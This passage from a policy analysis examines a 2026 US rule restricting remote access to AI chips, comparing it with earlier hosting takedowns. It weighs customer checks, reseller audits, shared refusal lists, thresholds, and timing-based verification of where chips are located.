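The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule's outside authorship has some practical importance because BIS still has to process the licences, answer exporters' questions and investigate breaches. It has at least published a set of frequently asked questions.

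Lawyers for the industry are more worried about how the rule treats past conduct. Morrison Foerster says that the rule makes "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of data centres that already served Chinese customers. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 supported those operators, as has the guidance on "bona fide operators" since May 2026. If the Bureau now believes that some of them needed a licence all along, companies that apply within the 90 days could be giving it evidence against themselves, which would discourage applications.

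The Bureau's main answer to its critics is that the rule removes an inconsistency. A Chinese company already needed a licence to own these chips anywhere in the world, but it could easily avoid that control by renting them. The Bureau calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It can also point to the exemption for recommender systems and the case-by-case review, which both allow for ordinary business.

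The argument about consistency is a good one, but it gives little evidence of whether the checks will work. The rule had been in force for 16 days by 5 December 2026, and existing services have until February to apply, so nobody can have measured its effect yet. Without a count of how many chips Chinese companies were renting abroad before November, there may be no baseline for comparison. The monthly reports on American companies' shipments will cover only the five listed countries.

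The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in January 2026. The bill would change the 2018 law behind the export regulations so that the Commerce Department could control remote access directly, instead of through its controls on chips. The department could then also cover foreign customers of data centres inside the United States. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Comments on the Bureau's rule close about two weeks after that Congress ends, on 19 January.

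## How far the hosting findings apply to compute

Until the November 2026 rule has results, hosting takedowns are the closest guide to its likely effects. Their effects usually wore off within weeks or months because customers could find another supplier. They lasted longest where few suppliers would accept the customers, as with the banks that processed payments for pirated software. Compute rules will probably follow the same pattern, but a company that wants thousands of chips for months faces a very different market from someone who wants eight chips for a week.

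### Who else would sell

| | Bulletproof hosting | Clusters of thousands of chips | Small GPU rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other sellers | Thousands | Four very large clouds and some smaller ones | Hundreds |
| Time to switch | Hours to days | Weeks to months | Minutes at some sellers |
| Stock before a rule | Weeks or months of spare domain names | Chips already bought or smuggled | Little needed |
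| Length of use | Often shorter than the time to detect it | Weeks or months | Hours to weeks |
| Resale | Common and hard to see | Common, usually under contract | Common |
| What the seller knows | Often a false name | A company name, perhaps not its owner | A card, an email address or a crypto wallet |

Large clusters appear to be a chokepoint. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from a few clouds, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. MaxiDed's merchants, by contrast, used 394 hosting companies.

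But ownership shares don't show how many sellers would accept a customer that the others had refused, and an evader needs only a small part of the market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61% of the $168 billion that businesses spent on cloud services of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). A seller with 1% would have taken about $1.7 billion. Renting 10,000 H100s for that quarter at $2.65 an hour would cost $58 million, or about 3% of that seller's revenue. The companies with around 1% include Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which have little reason to enforce American refusals, although US rules limit their supply of chips. ByteDance and INF Tech found their chips in Norway and Jakarta without going to any of the five giants.

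Scarcity probably protects large clusters better than concentration does. The commentator measuredai reports in *Neoclouds* that the one-year rental price of an H100 rose from about $1.95 to $2.65 an hour between May 2025 and May 2026, and that the largest deals run for several years. (Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.) A seller that can fill its data centre with lawful customers loses little by refusing a doubtful one. If prices fell and chips stood idle, refusals would cost more and evaders would find a new seller sooner. MaxiDed was in that position throughout, with far more packages than buyers.

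Chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a refused customer has to find an existing cluster with spare capacity.

Small rentals look much more like hosting, because there are many providers and customers can switch quickly. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) tracked 209 companies renting out AI chips, up from 124 a year earlier. The directory viabandwidth (2026) lists 588, though it had verified only 157 as direct operators from network evidence. Saturn Cloud, which sells software for neoclouds, says their customers can typically sign up, pay and start using chips in minutes, while getting H100s at Amazon often takes a support ticket and days or weeks of waiting.

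### Stocks, detection and names

Renters can't store chip-hours as spammers stored .cn names, but they can own chips, which keep working for years. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 45 clusters of 10,000. The figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from detected schemes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies university purchases and shipment through Southeast Asia among the likely routes. A Chinese company that loses access to a foreign cloud may therefore still have other chips, and these could last far longer than the spammers' six-week supply of names.

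Detection is easier for large clusters. If a job takes *L* days, stopping it on day *D* prevents (*L* − *D*)/*L* of it. Stopping a 60-day training run on day 14 prevents 77% of it, while a week-long rental would already be over. The seller of a large cluster also knows the size of the order before the job starts. However, the customer can save its progress and finish the run on someone else's chips, so the 77% holds only if nobody else will sell to the customer.

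Large customers sign contracts, so a provider that refuses one has a company name that the next seller could recognise. For a small rental, the provider may have only a card number, and refusing the customer then sends them elsewhere without identifying them. German prosecutors also had trouble identifying CyberBunker's customers.

### An illustrative model of recovery

If an action cuts activity by a share *d*, and activity then climbs back in a straight line over *R* weeks, the activity prevented is a triangle with height *d* and base *R*, which equals *d* × *R*/2 weeks of normal activity. With *d* = 0.6 and *R* = 18, close to the McColo case, one action prevents 5.4 weeks of normal activity, or about 10% of a year's activity if the authorities repeat it annually with the same effect.

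When substitutes are scarce, recovery may take longer, or some activity may never return. If a share *p* never returns, the first year's saving is (*d* − *p*) × *R*/2 + 52 × *p*. The numbers below are hypothetical, because nobody has measured *d*, *R* or *p* for compute.

| Case | *d* | *R* (weeks) | *p* | Weeks of activity saved in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to McColo | 0.6 | 18 | 0 | 5.4 (10%) |
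| Small rentals, quick replacement | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 (under 1%) |
| Scarce substitutes, slow recovery | 0.6 | 52 | 0 | 15.6 (30%) |
| Scarce substitutes, partial recovery | 0.6 | 18 | 0.2 | 14.0 (27%) |
| Small fall, slow recovery | 0.2 | 52 | 0 | 5.2 (10%) |

A 20% fall that takes a year to reverse is worth about as much as the 60% fall after the McColo takedown. Most of the gain from a compute rule would therefore come from closing off the alternatives, and a large fall in the first week would matter less.

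Stocks reduce the saving. If offenders have a stock that lasts *S* weeks while they look for a new supplier, activity falls only when it runs out, and by then the search is partly complete. The saving becomes *d* × (*R* − *S*)²/(2*R*). A six-week stock reduces the McColo figure from 5.4 weeks to 2.4.

The model also assumes that every action works as well as the one before, but when police seized booters a second time in 2023, the seizure worked less well than the first. The model suits spam better than AI training because spam stops when the servers stop, while no seller can take back a finished AI model. Cutting off a customer halfway through a training run delays the AI model by however long the customer takes to find other chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a related argument that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make control through a few cloud companies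 partly obsolete.

### Resellers and repeated ownership checks

MaxiDed's merchants hid the real users from its suppliers, so a know-your-customer rule for compute has to cover resellers' customers too. Resale is common in the compute market. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers.

A reseller may object to giving its customer list to a supplier that competes with it. An independent auditor could hold the list instead and tell the supplier only whether the customers passed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes something close to this for chip exporters. Accredited auditors or screening platforms would file a report on each customer above a threshold, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would compare the reports with export licences and shipping records to find missing reports.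 Renting compute creates no shipping record, so for cloud resellers the Bureau would need another source, such as the invoices the chips' owner sends them.

Sellers would also have to check ownership more than once. Aeza had a new front company within days of the US sanctions, and a Singaporean customer could come under Chinese ownership within months. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the checks they propose for chip exporters work before a sale and can't be used to monitor a buyer afterwards. Cloud companies are better placed to do this because they keep billing the customer and can stop the service.

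Cost is the main objection. Suppose a proper ownership check costs $5,000. Repeating it every three months would add 0.15% to the $3.3 million that a customer renting 759 H100s at $2 an hour pays per quarter. For a customer renting eight chips for a week, one check would cost nearly twice as much as the rental. Sellers could limit the cost by repeating the full check only when a director, payer or parent company changes, or when the order grows sharply. Automated screening platforms would help, but Avellar and Grunewald caution that they are only as good as their data. They would probably miss a new company whose owner appears in no database, and the agents who offered researchers anonymous companies could supply such a company.

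### Warning time

Stark's owners had twelve days' notice of EU sanctions, and the .cn spammers may also have had some warning. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule on 15 November, giving new customers four days' notice before it took effect. Data centres that already served Chinese customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

In the model, 90 days' notice with continued service works like a stock of nearly 13 weeks. If a customer can replace its supplier in 18 weeks, the notice cuts the saving from 5.4 weeks to 0.4. If replacement takes a year, the saving falls from 15.6 weeks to 8.8. Notice therefore removes a larger share of the saving when substitutes are easier to find.

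There is still a good case for notice. These operators had relied on the government's published opinions, and a sudden cut-off could hurt lawful customers if it bankrupted a small cloud provider. A ban on adding chips during the 90 days would stop customers from stocking up, though they could still look for another seller.

### Other countries and other chips

Rules in one country pushed spammers from .cn to .ru domains, and aurologic in Germany kept carrying Aeza's traffic after the United States and Britain had sanctioned Aeza. Compute rules have an advantage because US export law applies to American chips wherever they are. That law can make a foreign company liable, but it doesn't give investigators access to the company's records. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing chips through foreign resellers may be impractical without formal cooperation from other governments.

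Another common objection is that strict rules will drive customers to Chinese chips, which American law can't control in the same way. Some customers will switch, and a rule that counted only American chips would miss them, just as the Cambridge decoys missed booters that switched to direct attacks. But the smuggling estimates suggest that Chinese chips were not a full replacement, at least in 2024 and 2025. Buyers would hardly have taken the trouble and legal risk of smuggling hundreds of thousands of American chips if they could have bought equivalents at home. That could change as Chinese production improves.

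### Liability for suppliers

Upstream providers could have disconnected many bad hosts years earlier, but they had little reason to. Card banks and the Dutch company MIRhosting cut off bad customers once they themselves faced fines or arrest.

Nvidia and the companies that build its servers are currently not liable after a distributor resells the chips unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them, according to Avellar and Grunewald. They must ask questions if they see warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, but they may never see them because distributors seldom sell directly to users.

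Stricter liability could make suppliers refuse anyone who looks risky, as some banks in the field tests did with the Pakistani trust. Nvidia's reported 51% revenue rule could have a similar effect on clouds with many lawful Chinese customers. The law could protect suppliers that complete a defined set of checks, which would give them less reason to refuse customers who pass. Suppliers might then treat the checks as a formality, as many of the tested banks did. Auditing a random sample of customers would make that harder.

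### Thresholds and lawful customers

Thresholds spare small customers but encourage larger ones to split their orders between sellers. A limit on total use would catch some of this. For example, a rule could cover anyone who uses more than 550,000 chip-hours in a quarter, roughly what 759 chips use in a month. A customer with 700 H100s at each of five clouds would stay below the November threshold at all of them but cross the quarterly limit at each after 33 days. If the customer spread the same 3,500 chips over 30 clouds, it would stay under both limits but have only about 117 chips at each, too few for a large training run.

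Avellar and Grunewald suggest using billing records to audit compute use, by multiplying the number of chips by chip speed, time and average utilisation. Reports would go to the Bureau or accredited auditors twice a year, which would be too slow to stop a 60-day training run, much as eNom's suspensions came too late to stop the spam. The seller would need to run the calculation itself every week.

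Privacy is a serious objection to examining customers more closely. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, considered know-your-customer rules for clouds incompatible with other regulation such as privacy law. The objection is stronger against monitoring what customers compute than against counting chip-hours, which gives a provider no more information than billing does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy using signals such as power and network traffic, but the accuracy drops when customers spread training across providers. Detecting training also doesn't show whether the customer is forbidden to do it.

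Thresholds matter most for preventing wrongful refusals. If 20 of 10,000 customers were evaders, a check that catches 90% of evaders but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 18 evaders and about 100 lawful customers. If a threshold narrowed the group to 200 customers, including all 20 evaders, the same check would flag 18 evaders and about two lawful customers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association raised a version of this complaint about the Diffusion Rule, objecting that it controlled mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA, 2025). The November rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule (Morrison Foerster). The new threshold for remote access largely addresses the objection about cluster size, but the separate licence requirement for five listed countries does not.

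Full identity checks on small rentals would burden lawful customers and achieve little. Developers use neoclouds partly because they can start in minutes, and Saturn Cloud claims that a cheap one charges an eighth of Google's price for the same chip. If the checks drove small clouds out of business, ordinary customers would pay more, while evaders could move to whichever seller ignored the rule. *Beyond Training* similarly argues that identity checks suit a few customers with long jobs better than the many small automated requests handled by companies that sell answers from a finished model. A more proportionate minimum would be to require sellers to take payment in the customer's own name and respond to abuse complaints.

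Some refused customers would use stolen accounts, as phishers use stolen cards. This works for small rentals, where the owner may not notice for weeks. A thief who rented 759 H100s on somebody else's account would run up a bill of about $73,000 in two days, which most owners and cloud companies would notice.

### Shared refusal lists and appeals

A customer refused by one seller can apply to another unless sellers tell one another whom they have refused. Blocklists strengthened identity rules in Szurdi and Christin's model of domain registration, and a shared list of refused customers could do the same for compute. Avellar and Grunewald want cloud companies to share warning signs through a common platform, as US banks do to detect fraud. A list of company names alone would go out of date quickly, so the shared list would also have to include owners, directors and payment accounts.

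A shared list makes mistakes more damaging, because one seller's error affects the customer at every seller that uses the list. Sellers could also list customers simply because of a dispute. To limit the loss of privacy, sellers could share only the customer's identity, the type of reason for the listing and an expiry date. Even so, owners' names are personal data, so European sellers would need a legal basis for sharing them.

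The list therefore needs an appeals process. Publishing the number of appeals, the time taken and the share that succeed would help outsiders judge how accurate the list is, which they can't do for Tether's freezes. Evaders could use appeals to delay a refusal or learn how the seller caught them, so the refusal could stay in force during the appeal, and a reviewer could see the evidence without passing it all on to the customer. A lawful company in the middle of a training run would still lose time and money, so the reviewer should decide within days.

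### Checking where the chips are

Rules on renting are weaker if customers can buy smuggled chips instead. An advanced AI chip carries a secret cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity to a server at a known location. The server sends a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a two-millisecond round trip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply to a Singapore server over ordinary fibre.

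Owners can slow a chip's reply to a location check, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that faster connections could make it look nearer and that an attacker could take over one of the servers. The check also can't work while chips are in transit or storage. A chip that never answers is still a useful lead if a register records who bought it.

Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner that only physical inspections and this timing method met all his team's criteria, which included accuracy and security. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method in any of them.

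Inspectors can also be fooled. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro set up replica servers with copied serial numbers in place of machines they had already sent to China. Non-working replicas could not have answered a timed message.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At $12.5 million a year, finding a tenth of the estimated 225,000 chips smuggled annually would cost about $560 a chip, not counting investigations. American officials couldn't easily retrieve a chip from China, so the benefit would come from catching the smugglers and refusing their next orders. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

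The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The SIA called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia, an SIA member, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Foster's account in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In mid-November, senators were considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill.

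Opponents also fear surveillance. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would limit what the government sees, but customers would still have to trust the manufacturer.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in a Singapore server could be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. Checking the chip's location by timing its reply to a signal can't distinguish between the two, and Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed's sites had the same limitation. Location checks can close off smuggled chips as a substitute for rented compute, but customer checks are still needed to establish who is using the chips that remain where they should be.
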